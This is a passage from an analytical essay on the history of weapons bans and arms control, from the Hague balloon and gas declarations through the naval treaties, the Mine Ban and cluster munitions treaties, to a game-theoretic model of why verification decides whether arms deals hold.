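The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects. The writer Evgeny Morozov quotes his summary in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is apparent, change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming". *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups that have formed around the technology and want to keep it. For a weapon, these would include the officers who trained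 with it and the firms that build it.

Early rules have a mixed record. The limits on bombing and submarine warfare collapsed in the world wars, but the bans on nuclear weapons in orbit and on blinding lasers have held so far.

### Bombing from the air

At the Hague peace conference of 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons or by "other new methods" like them. Captain William Crozier, an American delegate, explained that balloons were too inaccurate to be useful. Their bombs might well fall on people who had no part in the fighting, which would not help the attacker. He expected the technology to improve, so he proposed a time limit.

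By the second conference, in 1907, there were steerable airships and the first aeroplanes. The Lieber Institute's *Modern Attack Balloons and the 1907 Hague Balloons Declaration* (2026) reports that France, Germany and Russia, which had air programmes, refused to renew the ban, while Britain and the United States, which had almost none, accepted it. Of 44 states, 27 signed. The ban had been easy to agree eight years earlier, but the new version was nearly worthless because it applied only in wars where every participant had joined it.

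France proposed a different rule, which the conference adopted. An existing article banned the bombardment of undefended towns, and the delegates added the words "by any means whatsoever" to cover attack from the air. The article made sense for armies on the ground, which had no need to shell a town they could walk into. But a bomber cannot occupy a town, and its targets are often factories and railways far behind the front. The article also did not define how much defence made a town "defended".

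Italy, which had not signed the 1907 ban, used airships against Ottoman forces in Libya. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* relays a newspaper report that one bomb landed in a street near Tripoli, killing four non-combatants and wounding ten. In August 1914 a German airship bombed the Belgian city of Liège and killed nine civilians. Scharre and Lamberth say Germany's airship attacks came despite the Hague prohibitions, but the raid on Liège probably broke neither rule, because the 1899 ban had expired, Germany had not signed the 1907 ban, and Liège was a fortress.

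German air raids killed about 1,400 people in Britain during the First World War. They did little military damage, but they persuaded many officers that bombing cities could break a country's will to fight. Hugh Trenchard, the head of the Royal Air Force, claimed that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its physical effect, apparently without evidence. Britain built a long-range bomber force partly because of that belief.

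Experts drafted better rules in 1923. These would have limited bombing to military targets and barred crews from attacking a target if they could not hit it without bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front line, crews could still have bombed a town if the troops there were important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government formally adopted the rules. When war began in September 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt asked the warring countries not to bomb civilians or "unfortified cities", and Britain, France and Germany agreed.

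Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences. Poland could hardly retaliate, and managed only one air attack on Germany. Hitler was much more careful with Britain, which could retaliate. He ordered his air force to attack only military targets there and reserved any decision on "terror attacks" for himself. After German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam in May 1940, Britain began to bomb oil plants, railways and factories inside Germany. On the night of 24 August, some German crews lost their way and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, Hitler launched the Blitz, and neither side held back after that. The Royal Air Force later estimated that more than 20 German cities were at least 40 per cent destroyed.

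Scharre and Lamberth blame the attacks on cities on accident, miscalculation and anger, since neither government had decided that it would gain from them. The accident probably explains when the attacks began better than why they happened. British bombers were already so inaccurate that raids on factories meant bombing the towns around them. Neither government's crews could reliably obey an order to spare civilians.

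The 1907 balloon ban is still formally in force, because it was to last until a third peace conference that never met. The US War Department announced in May 1942 that the ban "is not binding and will not be observed". Ukraine has recently sent cheap balloons with satellite positioning and explosives against Russian oil refineries. Neither Ukraine nor Russia is a party to the ban, but the United States and China are. Colonel Ted Richard, writing for the Lieber Institute, wants the United States to withdraw so that it can use such balloons itself.

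### Submarines and merchant crews

At the 1899 Hague conference, Russia proposed a ban on submarines. Many delegates thought these short-range boats would be useful only for defending coasts, mostly by small countries that could not afford a large navy. The conference voted the ban down. A Belgian delegate claimed in 1907 that most governments had been ready to accept it if everyone else did.

Submarines therefore came under rules that navies had developed for surface ships. A warship could fire on an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship and search it. If the merchant ship carried war supplies, the warship's captain could seize it. He could sometimes sink it, but only after taking the crew to safety. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The U.S. Understanding of the Laws of Naval Warfare*, sinking a merchant ship with people aboard would have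 counted as "unjustifiable homicide".

A submarine could hardly follow this procedure. It had to surface to give a warning, which gave away its position and exposed it to ramming or to a single hidden gun. It had no room for another ship's crew and too few sailors to sail a captured ship home.

German submarines nevertheless tried to obey the rules at first. Britain had begun to arm merchant ships in 1913. Churchill told Parliament that they would use their guns only against armed merchant ships, but their secret instructions were to open fire on any submarine pursuing them with obvious hostile intent. In November 1914 Britain declared the whole North Sea a military area. Germany responded in February 1915 by declaring a war zone around the British Isles, where it would sink merchant ships without warning. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only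 to stop and search them. Germany was willing, but Britain refused.

In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner Lusitania, killing more than 1,000 people, 128 of them American. American protests brought back some restraint for over a year. Germany abandoned it early in 1917, hoping to break the stalemate, and the United States entered the war that April.

After the war, Britain again proposed abolishing submarines, but France and others refused. The naval powers instead wrote the old rule into a treaty in 1930 and repeated it in a 1936 protocol. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting the crew in a place of safety, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the weather was good enough and land or another ship was near. Hoffman, in *Legal Aspects of Submarine Warfare*, counts 48 countries bound by the protocol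 and finds that they consistently violated it during the Second World War. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the protocol. But merchant ships could now radio a submarine's position to British warships, and within weeks Germany was allowing attacks without warning in a growing list of cases. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

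Ignorance may excuse the delegates of 1899, who could not have known what submarines would become, but not those of 1936, who had seen the rule fail. By then the second half of Collingridge's dilemma applied, because although Britain depended on merchant shipping and wanted submarines gone, other navies relied on them. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that a complete ban might have worked better than a rule on how to use submarines. A ban is plausible for 1899 but much less so for 1922, because the governments that wanted submarines would not have signed one.

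### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. It also bans military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on the Moon. The main prohibition, on weapons of mass destruction, came from a UN resolution of October 1963. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) gives some credit for that resolution to Raymond Garthoff, an American official who worked out the idea with a Soviet counterpart.

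The United States and the Soviet Union lost very little by agreeing. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, and its owner has to control and maintain it from the ground. A missile in a silo avoids these problems, and the treaty did not affect such missiles, even though their warheads pass through space. It also allowed conventional weapons in orbit. Only these two countries could have put a bomb in orbit in the 1960s, so the agreement did not depend on dozens of governments.

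The ban on weapons in orbit included no means of inspecting satellites, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes partly to politics and partly to the technology of the time. In 1967 the Soviet Union was testing a missile that sent its payload into a low orbit and brought it down before it completed a full orbit. The Johnson administration chose not to treat such tests as a violation, as The Space Review describes, and this narrow reading preserved the treaty.

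No country is known to have broken the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. But countries may now have more reason to break it, because a nuclear explosion in orbit could disable the satellites on which armies and economies depend. *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), from the Geneva security institute GCSP, reports renewed concern that a country might place a nuclear weapon in orbit.

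### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, lasers were good enough for armies to consider using them to blind soldiers permanently. China and the United States were developing weapons to injure eyesight. In October 1995 the parties to the CCW adopted Protocol IV, which bans the use or transfer of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only "one of their combat functions". It protects "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses.

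| Laser | Status under Protocol IV |
| --- | --- |
| Weapon designed to blind people permanently | Banned |
| "Dazzler" that blinds people temporarily | Legal |
| Range-finder or target marker that blinds someone by accident | Legal |
| Laser that damages cameras and electronic sights | Legal |
| Weapon that burns its target, even a person | Legal under the protocol, within the general laws of war |

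Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that the rule in the last row is odd, because a laser may kill a soldier but nobody may design one to blind him. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which led the campaign for the ban, had argued that soldiers recover from most wounds but never from blindness. Just Security objects that better treatment for blindness could make this argument obsolete.

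Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, a 2015 memo to CCW delegates, uses the conference records to explain why governments agreed to ban blinding lasers. Many spoke of humanity, and the Swiss delegate said that "[n]obody had ever lost a war by remaining human". The ICRC showed photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. It also argued, more practically, that a blinding laser would cost no more than a rifle and would soon reach terrorists and criminals. Experts at its 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would keep their advantage for 20 or 30 years at most, so their armies would be better off if nobody had the weapon.

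The conditions that governments set for a ban on blinding lasers are better evidence of why they agreed to it than their delegates' public statements. The United States accepted the ban only if it could keep lasers for targeting, range-finding and disabling optical equipment. Japan wanted to protect lasers used for guidance and measurement, and Sweden said that no modern army, including its own, would accept limits on laser technology in general. The protocol met all these demands. Armies gave up one use of lasers and kept the rest, including dazzlers, which can often do much the same job. Scharre and Lamberth found in 2022 that no military had fielded a blinding laser, although many could have built one.

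### Intended effect and technical detail

Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a ban on a new weapon is more likely to succeed if it focuses on what the weapon is intended to do than if it specifies technical details. A limit on laser power, for example, might have outlawed useful range-finders while allowing a weaker laser that still blinded people. The 1899 declaration on poison gas covered only gas delivered by projectiles, so it did not cover the chlorine that Germany released from canisters in 1915.

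The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 contains both kinds of rule. Russian engineers had developed a bullet that exploded on hitting even a soft target, such as a person, and the Russian government called a conference to ban it. The delegates agreed to outlaw explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire tracer rounds and small grenades that break the weight limit. But they have generally not used bullets meant to explode inside the body, which the ban was meant to prevent.

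Expanding bullets are a partial exception. The 1899 ban describes them physically, as bullets that "expand or flatten easily in the human body", and armies have mostly obeyed it even though police forces use such bullets regularly. The evidence for the general finding is also thin, because there are only a handful of cases and blinding lasers were easy to give up however diplomats worded the ban.

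Rules based on intent also seem to work better when they govern how engineers design a weapon than when they govern how soldiers use it. The draft air rules of 1923 prohibited bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civilian population", but a government could always claim that it had been aiming at a military target, such as a railway station. The purpose a weapon was designed for is harder to disguise because it affects the hardware, manuals and training. This advantage is smaller when the purpose depends on software, which an army can update.

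### Whether blinding lasers are a precedent for autonomous weapons

Human Rights Watch offered the ban on blinding lasers as a model for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the two kinds of weapon have little in common. She drew on her own study of past bans and one by Sean Watts to list twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Most of these conditions favoured the laser ban, but only one, public campaigning, clearly favours a ban on autonomous weapons. The table gives some of the main contrasts.

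| Condition | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Another weapon can do the job | Yes, dazzlers often can | Not where people would die or react too slowly |
| Governments understand the effects | Yes | Only partly |
| Armies do not yet use it | Yes | No |
| It causes needless injury | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The ban has clear limits | Yes | No agreed definition |
| The public is campaigning | Yes | Yes |

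Crootof adds that violations would be very hard to identify, because autonomy is hidden inside the machine. She thinks autonomous weapons are much more like crossbows and submarines, which states failed to ban, than like blinding lasers.

In the memo that Crootof was criticising, Human Rights Watch had already conceded that autonomous weapons might transform warfare, while blinding lasers would not have, but it argued that this made a ban more urgent. Crootof answered that it had not considered how the differences between the two weapons would affect governments' willingness to give them up. She is right about this, because a weapon that could transform warfare gives governments more reason to keep their own, as well as more reason to want their rivals' banned.

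The argument about proliferation applies better to autonomous weapons. Autonomous guidance is cheap, as the minicomputer in the Zaporizhzhia attack shows, so no army can expect to be the only one that has it for long. An army at peace might therefore prefer that nobody had it. But Ukraine and Russia are at war, and care more about the next few months than about who will own such weapons in 20 years. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cable could replace some autonomous ones, much as dazzlers replaced blinding lasers, but only within the length of the cable.

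Events since 2015 have mostly strengthened Crootof's case. Human Rights Watch wrote that year that fully autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but by 2026 both armies in Ukraine were at least testing drones that pick their own targets. Still, while her conditions make a ban more likely, not all of them have to be met. For example, governments outlawed anti-personnel mines in 1997 after armies had relied on them for decades.

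Crootof favours regulation over a ban. She proposes a framework treaty on autonomous weapons, with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. The CCW has the same structure, which let its members add a ban on blinding lasers 15 years after writing the original treaty.

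## Rules made after a weapon had shown its harm or cost

Governments have several times agreed to control a weapon after its effects were clear, though Collingridge's dilemma implies that control is hardest then. They renounced poison gas after a war in which both sides had used it, scrapped battleships still under construction, and outlawed anti-personnel mines, which armies had laid since the Second World War. The harm these weapons did explains less of governments' willingness to act than speakers at the time suggested. Cost and doubts about whether the weapons were worth having also mattered.

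### Poison gas, 1899 to 1925

At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to give up "projectiles the sole object of which" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. The *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* did not cover gas released from canisters. It also arguably did not cover shells that held both gas and shrapnel, because they had a second object, and it stopped applying if a country that had not agreed to it joined the war.

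France and Germany both tried gas early in the First World War. French police had used tear-gas grenades to catch a gang of bank robbers, and in August 1914 French soldiers threw some at the Germans, but the gas dispersed in the open air. That October, Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with a chemical irritant at British troops, with no effect. In January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear-gas shells at Russian positions, where the gas turned to liquid in the cold.

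Germany's first successful large gas attack came near Ypres, in Belgium, on 22 April 1915. Soldiers opened 5,730 canisters by hand and let the wind carry 170 tons of chlorine towards the French and British lines. The cloud killed or injured about 6,000 French troops and others fled, but the Germans were reluctant to walk into their own gas and failed to exploit the gap in the line. Britain and France protested that the attack was illegal, and Germany replied that a canister was not a projectile. Scharre and Lamberth accept that this was technically correct, but note that Germany had already fired gas shells twice.

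A few months later, at Loos, British troops released chlorine in the same way, and the wind blew it back over them. Both sides then began firing gas from artillery and stopped pretending to obey the declaration. The horror of Ypres made the armies that had suffered it want gas of their own and did nothing to restrain them.

By the end of the First World War, the two sides had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, or one death for more than 700 shells. Deaths understate its effect, since gas injured many more people and forced armies to fight in masks. But it was a poor way to kill troops with protective gear, and it had little influence on who won.

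Some officers still wanted gas. General Amos Fries, the head of the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought it as "sportsman-like" as the machine gun. Most governments disagreed, and in 1922 the main victors of the war signed a treaty that banned gas. The treaty never took effect because France did not ratify it, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 repeated the ban and extended it to bacteriological weapons.

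The Protocol covered any method of delivery, which closed the canister loophole, but it banned only the use of gas. Many governments declared when they ratified it that they would no longer feel bound if an enemy used gas against them, so for them it amounted to a promise not to use gas first.

### Why armies held back gas in the Second World War

In the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas. Their armies hardly used gas in battle, even though their air forces burned cities. A few isolated gas incidents in Poland may have been accidents or the work of soldiers acting without orders.

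Respect for the law cannot be the main reason countries held back from using gas in the Second World War. The United States held back even though it, like Japan, had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. Italy had ratified it and still used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Moral revulsion cannot be the main reason either, at least for Germany, which murdered people in gas chambers while its army kept gas off the battlefield.

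Scharre and Lamberth put more weight on gas's low military value. Britain's plans for resisting a German invasion support this view. British commanders expected explosive bombs to work better than gas against troops landing on the beaches, and meant to save the gas for any ports Germany captured, where dockworkers would have no masks. But gas must have had some military value, or countries would not have stored so much of it and Japan would not have used it against China.

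Japan used gas against China, which had no chemical weapons to reply with, and Italy ran no such risk in Ethiopia either. This suggests that fear of retaliation kept the major powers from using gas on each other, since whoever used it first could expect the same in return within days, for little gain. The explanation is weakest for 1945, when the United States considered using gas in its planned invasion of Japan and Japan could have done little to American cities in reply. The war ended before the invasion, so nobody knows whether American restraint would have lasted.

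Gas's low military value and the fear of retaliation probably worked together, since a government will risk retaliation only for a weapon that might win the war. In 1915 nobody knew whether gas was such a weapon. All sides were desperate to break the stalemate, and Germany feared that France would use gas first, a fear that false American newspaper reports of a French gas shell may have strengthened. By 1939 every general staff knew what gas could and could not do. Collingridge's dilemma had a benefit here, since the late rule was easier to keep than the early one because experience had shown how little each side was giving up.

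The Protocol still helped in one respect. It set a simple ban on all gas, so each side could easily tell whether the other had broken it. A rule that allowed some gases, or some targets, would have led to arguments over every case.

### Iraq, Syria and the 1993 convention

Gas remained useful against people without masks or the means to retaliate. Egypt used it in Yemen in the 1960s. Iraq used it extensively in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Scharre and Lamberth say Iran used it too, but the evidence against Iran is much weaker.

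The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further than the Protocol. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling chemical weapons as well as using them, and requires members to destroy any they have. An international body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, checks that they do. Members had destroyed 99 per cent of declared stocks by 2022, and the United States destroyed the last of its own in July 2023.

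Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and used chemical weapons before and after doing so. Its government faced rebels and civilians who could not respond in kind, and it evidently cared little about foreign opinion. The convention made it possible to remove most of Syria's declared stock, but a government willing to lie could hide some weapons or make more.

*Regulating new tools of warfare*, a study by the Canadian disarmament group Project Ploughshares, argues that governments have usually banned weapons only after seeing the harm they do in war. Gas fits this pattern. After the harm of 1915 to 1918, governments took seven years to promise not to use gas and another 68 to ban the weapon itself. By then the United States and the Soviet Union had experimented with gas throughout the Cold War and found little need for it. Iraq's attacks probably gave the negotiators more urgency,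 but the strongest armies accepted a full ban because they could do without gas.

### Battleships and the cost of the next race

Countries limited battleships because of their cost, not because they were cruel. The race that had begun with HMS Dreadnought resumed after the First World War, with new competitors in place of Germany. The United States was building ten battleships and six battlecruisers under its 1916 programme, and Japan's parliament had voted for eight of each. Britain had the largest fleet, but much of it was becoming obsolete, as the naval affairs website CIMSEC notes, and a pause in building would preserve its lead in numbers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Treaty Cruisers* (1931) described a British Admiralty that could not afford to continue the race but could not drop out if others went on.

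American politics prompted the negotiations. The country was in recession, voters wanted lower spending, and Senator William Borah was pressing for a disarmament conference. President Warren Harding resisted at first, then adopted the idea. According to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties, he planned to talk sweetly to the other powers and to tell them "God damn you, it's a race!" if they refused.

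On 12 November 1921, President Harding's secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the conference in Washington by listing the ships that each navy should scrap. According to Associated Press' *Hughes Thrills Arms Delegates* (1921), the list came to 66 capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), totalling 1,878,043 tons. The offer was hard to dismiss as a trick because it began with American losses. The United States would give up 45 per cent of the tonnage, more than Britain or Japan. Its share included 15 unfinished ships on which, Hughes told the delegates, it had already spent more than $330 million (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*).

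The five main naval powers signed a treaty on 6 February 1922. The table lists its principal limits, taken from the text in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922).

| | Capital ships kept at first | Later limit on capital ships (tons) | Limit on aircraft carriers (tons) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 18 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 22 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
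| Japan | 10 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 10 | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The American, British and Japanese limits were in the ratio 5:5:3. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no country could start building one for ten years. Owners had six months to strip a condemned ship of its guns and other combat equipment, and 18 months to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. The owners met these deadlines. The treaty required no inspections, since rivals could watch the shipyards.

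Japan was the hardest to persuade. Its naval planners expected a single decisive battle against the Americans in the western Pacific and doubted that 60 per cent of the American tonnage would be enough to win it. American codebreakers were reading Tokyo's cables, which confirmed press reports of the terms Japan would accept. In return for accepting the ratio, the head of the Japanese delegation, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, asked for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific. This would stop the United States from building new bases in Guam or the Philippines, so an American fleet would have to fight far from fuel and repairs. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō also saw that the treaty would shrink the American fleet as well as his own. Without it, the United States could have outbuilt Japan by far more than five to three.

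Cost explains better than obsolescence why governments gave up battleships. The treaty's preamble gives "the burdens of competition in armament" as a reason for it. Doubts about the battleship's usefulness did make politicians more willing to listen. The First World War had produced no decisive battle between battleships, German submarines had done far more damage, and Colonel Billy Mitchell of the US Army was insisting that aircraft could sink any battleship. But most admirals thought the treaty endangered their countries. Britain and Japan each bargained hard to save a prized ship, the Hood and the Mutsu respectively, which they would hardly have done for a weapon they considered obsolete.

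### From battleships to cruisers

Hughes had also proposed limiting cruisers and destroyers to 450,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 270,000 tons for Japan, with separate limits on submarines. France had accepted a third of the American tonnage in capital ships but refused to make matching cuts in smaller warships. A French statement printed in Evening Post's *A Frank Statement* (1921) explained that France had long coasts and distant colonies to defend. The treaty therefore limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could own.

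Navies responded by building cruisers up to the limit. Few earlier cruisers had been as large or as heavily armed, but now any navy with smaller ones risked facing ships built to the maximum. Cruisers of this size became standard, and sailors called them "treaty cruisers". Over the next five years, Britain laid down almost twice as much warship tonnage as the United States and Japan combined.

The treaty also steered spending toward aircraft carriers. Each navy could convert two condemned hulls into carriers, which produced the American Lexington and Saratoga and the Japanese Akagi and Kaga. Navies had already filled their battleship allowances, while their carrier allowances were mostly empty. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) argue in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that this difference contributed significantly to the carrier's later rise.

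A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried to limit cruisers and failed. Britain wanted 70 of them to protect its trade routes, though Churchill, then its finance minister, dismissed the subject as "silly little cruisers". Britain also quarrelled with the United States over the ships' size and guns.

The stock-market crash of 1929 made governments keen to save money again. In London in 1930, the three leading naval powers agreed how many cruisers with 8-inch guns each could have: 15 for the British Empire, 18 for the United States and 12 for Japan, according to figures Britain's navy minister gave Parliament in Hansard (1930). The United States would finish its last three only between 1936 and 1938, so Japan's position would look better until then. The London treaty also extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936.

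The London terms caused an uproar in Tokyo. Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the naval staff and no ally of the Katō who had gone to Washington, insisted on 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers. The prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, needed the emperor's help to get the treaty through. An ultranationalist shot Hamaguchi later that year, and he died of his wounds in 1931. *The Revolt against the Washington Treaty* (Asada, 1993) uses Japanese naval records to trace how opposition to the limits grew among officers from the 1920s. In the years after the London treaty, Katō Kanji's faction drove its supporters out of influential posts.

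On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the Washington treaty required. Its ambassador's note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, demanded "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan wanted the same upper limit as Britain and the United States, but both refused. Japan's delegates walked out of the last conference in January 1936, and the limits expired at the end of that year.

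Meanwhile, the treaty had little support left, because it rested on saving money and governments now wanted to spend. In the 1920s they had believed that spending less on warships would help their economies. By the mid-1930s, borrowing to build warships seemed to be reviving output, quickly in Japan and more slowly in Britain and the United States. American and British leaders also expected to win any new naval race, so they did not try very hard to prevent one.

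### Landmines and the move out of the consensus forum

An anti-personnel mine costs very little and keeps working for years after a war ends. Protocol II of the CCW set the first international rules on its use in 1980. Armies could lay mines near a town only if an enemy military objective was close by or they put up signs or fences to warn civilians. They could scatter mines from aircraft or artillery only if they could record their location accurately or the mines would deactivate themselves.

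The rules failed badly. Few countries joined the protocol, many armies ignored it, and some laid mines specifically to hurt civilians. It also did not apply to civil wars, in which armies and rebels laid a large share of the mines. A widely quoted estimate from the mid-1990s was that more than 110 million mines lay in the ground in 68 countries. Mines killed thousands of civilians and injured tens of thousands.

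In 1991 the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation and Medico, a German aid group, decided to campaign together for a ban on landmines. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines started a year later with six organisations and soon attracted dozens more. In 1993 France asked for a review of the CCW's rules on mines, but at the review conference in 1995 only 14 governments supported a ban. Because the CCW works by consensus, the most reluctant governments determined how strict the rules could be. In 1996 the members adopted a stricter protocol that still allowed anti-personnel mines.

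The campaigners and the 14 governments had begun to meet separately. In October 1996 Canada hosted 75 countries in Ottawa and challenged them to return the following year to conclude a treaty. In 1997, 122 countries signed the Mine Ban Treaty. Its members undertake "never under any circumstances" to use anti-personnel mines, but it allows mines set off by vehicles, even when these carry devices that will kill a person who tries to move them.

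Support could grow that fast because governments no longer had to win over the opponents of a ban. The drawback was that the United States, Russia and China stayed out, although all three accepted the weaker CCW protocol of 1996. Supporters of a ban thus ended up with both a strict rule without the largest military powers and a looser one with them.

The ban has had a large effect on its members, which numbered 164 by 2022. By then, countries had destroyed or otherwise given up more than 53 million stockpiled mines. The ban also had some influence on non-members. In 2014 the United States, which had still not joined, promised not to use anti-personnel mines outside the Korean Peninsula. But the ban did not stop Russia from using at least seven types of these mines in Ukraine in the first months of its 2022 invasion, according to a Human Rights Watch report that Scharre and Lamberth cite.

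Harm to civilians clearly motivated the campaign, and without the campaign there would have been no treaty in 1997. Yet mines had been harming civilians for half a century. The change was that the Cold War had ended, and many European governments no longer expected an invasion that minefields might slow. Scharre and Lamberth suspect these governments felt they were giving up a weapon they were not using anyway. Project Ploughshares argues instead that negotiating a ban can itself lower a weapon's perceived value, so that armies come to reject what they once called indispensable.

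In 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, Ukraine and Finland both suggested that they might leave the treaty, and several of Russia's neighbours have since left. This is evidence against the account in which the campaign permanently changed how armies valued mines, because a new threat should then have made little difference. For these countries, at least, the low value of mines depended on peace, and the stigma seems to have been stronger in countries that felt safe.

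### Cluster munitions and what the definition left out

Many of the same organisations then campaigned against cluster munitions, which are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter bomblets over a wide area. The main objection was to bomblets that fail to explode and lie on the ground until somebody picks them up. Failure rates of 5 to 15 per cent were common. In Kosovo in 1999, the United States and Britain reportedly dropped 2,000 cluster bombs containing 380,000 bomblets. A 5 per cent failure rate would have left about 19,000 of them unexploded. The government of Laos has reported that unexploded bombs make 37 per cent of the country's farmable land unsafe.

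In December 2008, 94 countries signed a ban on cluster munitions in Oslo, again outside the CCW. By 2022 the treaty had 123 members, and 29 countries had destroyed their whole stockpiles. Scharre and Lamberth found no case of a signatory using the weapon, but Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, which had not signed, all used it.

Some of the signatories wanted to keep their modern munitions, so they wrote the definition of a cluster munition to exclude them. A weapon is exempt if it holds fewer than ten submunitions, each of which weighs more than four kilograms and can destroy itself, deactivate itself and "detect and engage a single target object". Australia made sure that this would exempt an artillery shell it owned, which releases two submunitions that search for tanks. The harm to civilians came from unreliable bomblets scattered blindly, so the negotiators treated a sensor that finds its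 own target as a safeguard, although campaigners against autonomous weapons object to much the same feature.

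## Why verification decides most arms control

Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping an agreement, either through its rivals' intelligence or through inspections it accepts. Anyone can check whether the treaty on cluster munitions exempts a weapon by taking the weapon apart, because the exemption depends on how many submunitions it holds and how much each one weighs. Most limits are harder to check, because a government can hide a weapon or pass it off as something civilian.

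In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is the transparency–security trade-off, which American and Soviet negotiators ran into in 1946. A government that wants to prove its honesty can let its rivals inspect, but governments refuse because inspectors see more than the weapons they came to count. People often blame failed arms talks on the fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman find this explanation incomplete because inspections could ease that fear.

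### When a deal works without inspectors

In Coe and Vaynman's model, two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory. State B might build a new weapon, and state A wants to prevent it. They play in short rounds:

1. A either acts against B, for example by attacking it or by building more weapons of its own, or offers B a share of what they dispute.
2. B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to accept the offer. If B rejects it, a war or an arms race follows.
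3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in the weapon.
4. If the investment succeeds, everyone learns of the weapon at once. If it fails, A may still find out that B tried.

Without a deal, A offers only as much as it must to avoid a fight. A better-armed B could demand more, so B invests, and A may attack or arm in response. Under a deal, A offers B a larger share for as long as it sees no sign of cheating. When B admits no inspectors, such a deal is possible if and only if

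δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG.

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| δ | What a payoff in the next round is worth today, as a fraction between 0 and 1 |
| λ | The chance that one round of investment produces the weapon |
| τ | The chance that A detects an investment that has not succeeded |
| S | What the two states together save by avoiding arms and conflict, which is the most A can offer B for complying |
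| k | What one round of investment costs B |
| G | What B gains from having the weapon, compared with what it gets if A catches and punishes it |

The right side is B's expected gain from cheating. The left side is B's expected loss, the reward S multiplied by the chance that A learns of the cheating. A learns of it if the investment succeeds, or if the investment fails and A detects it anyway.

An example with illustrative numbers, which are not from Coe and Vaynman, shows how sensitive the condition is. Suppose the disputed good yields 1 every round forever, which is worth 10 today if δ = 0.9. Without a deal, A would attack, leaving A with 7 and B with 2, so avoiding war saves S = 10 − (7 + 2) = 1. If B already had the weapon, it could get 7, so G = 7 − 2 = 5. Each round of investment costs B 0.1.

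If λ is 0.1, B's expected gain from cheating is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.35. Its expected loss is 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), which reaches 0.35 when τ is about 0.32. A therefore needs roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting each failed attempt. If λ doubles to 0.2, the expected gain rises to 0.80, and τ must be about 0.86.

A larger G also calls for closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons is easier to police than a complete ban, because a few secret bombs matter much less to a state that already has 100.

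Once λ passes about 0.22, the example has no solution, because B is so likely to finish the weapon in a single round that even certain detection comes too late to deter it. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming rounds are short, so that A always gets a report before B can get far. That assumption is reasonable for a battleship but much less so for a weapon that an army can change by loading new software.

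### What inspectors can give away

If inspections only raised τ, B would welcome them, because a deal leaves it better off than a war or an arms race. Some level of inspection would then always make a deal possible, no matter how tempting the weapon was. But an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also sees its radars, guards and fuel tanks, and A can use that information in an attack. Inspections must therefore reveal enough for A to catch cheating, but not so much that A would rather attack than keep the deal.

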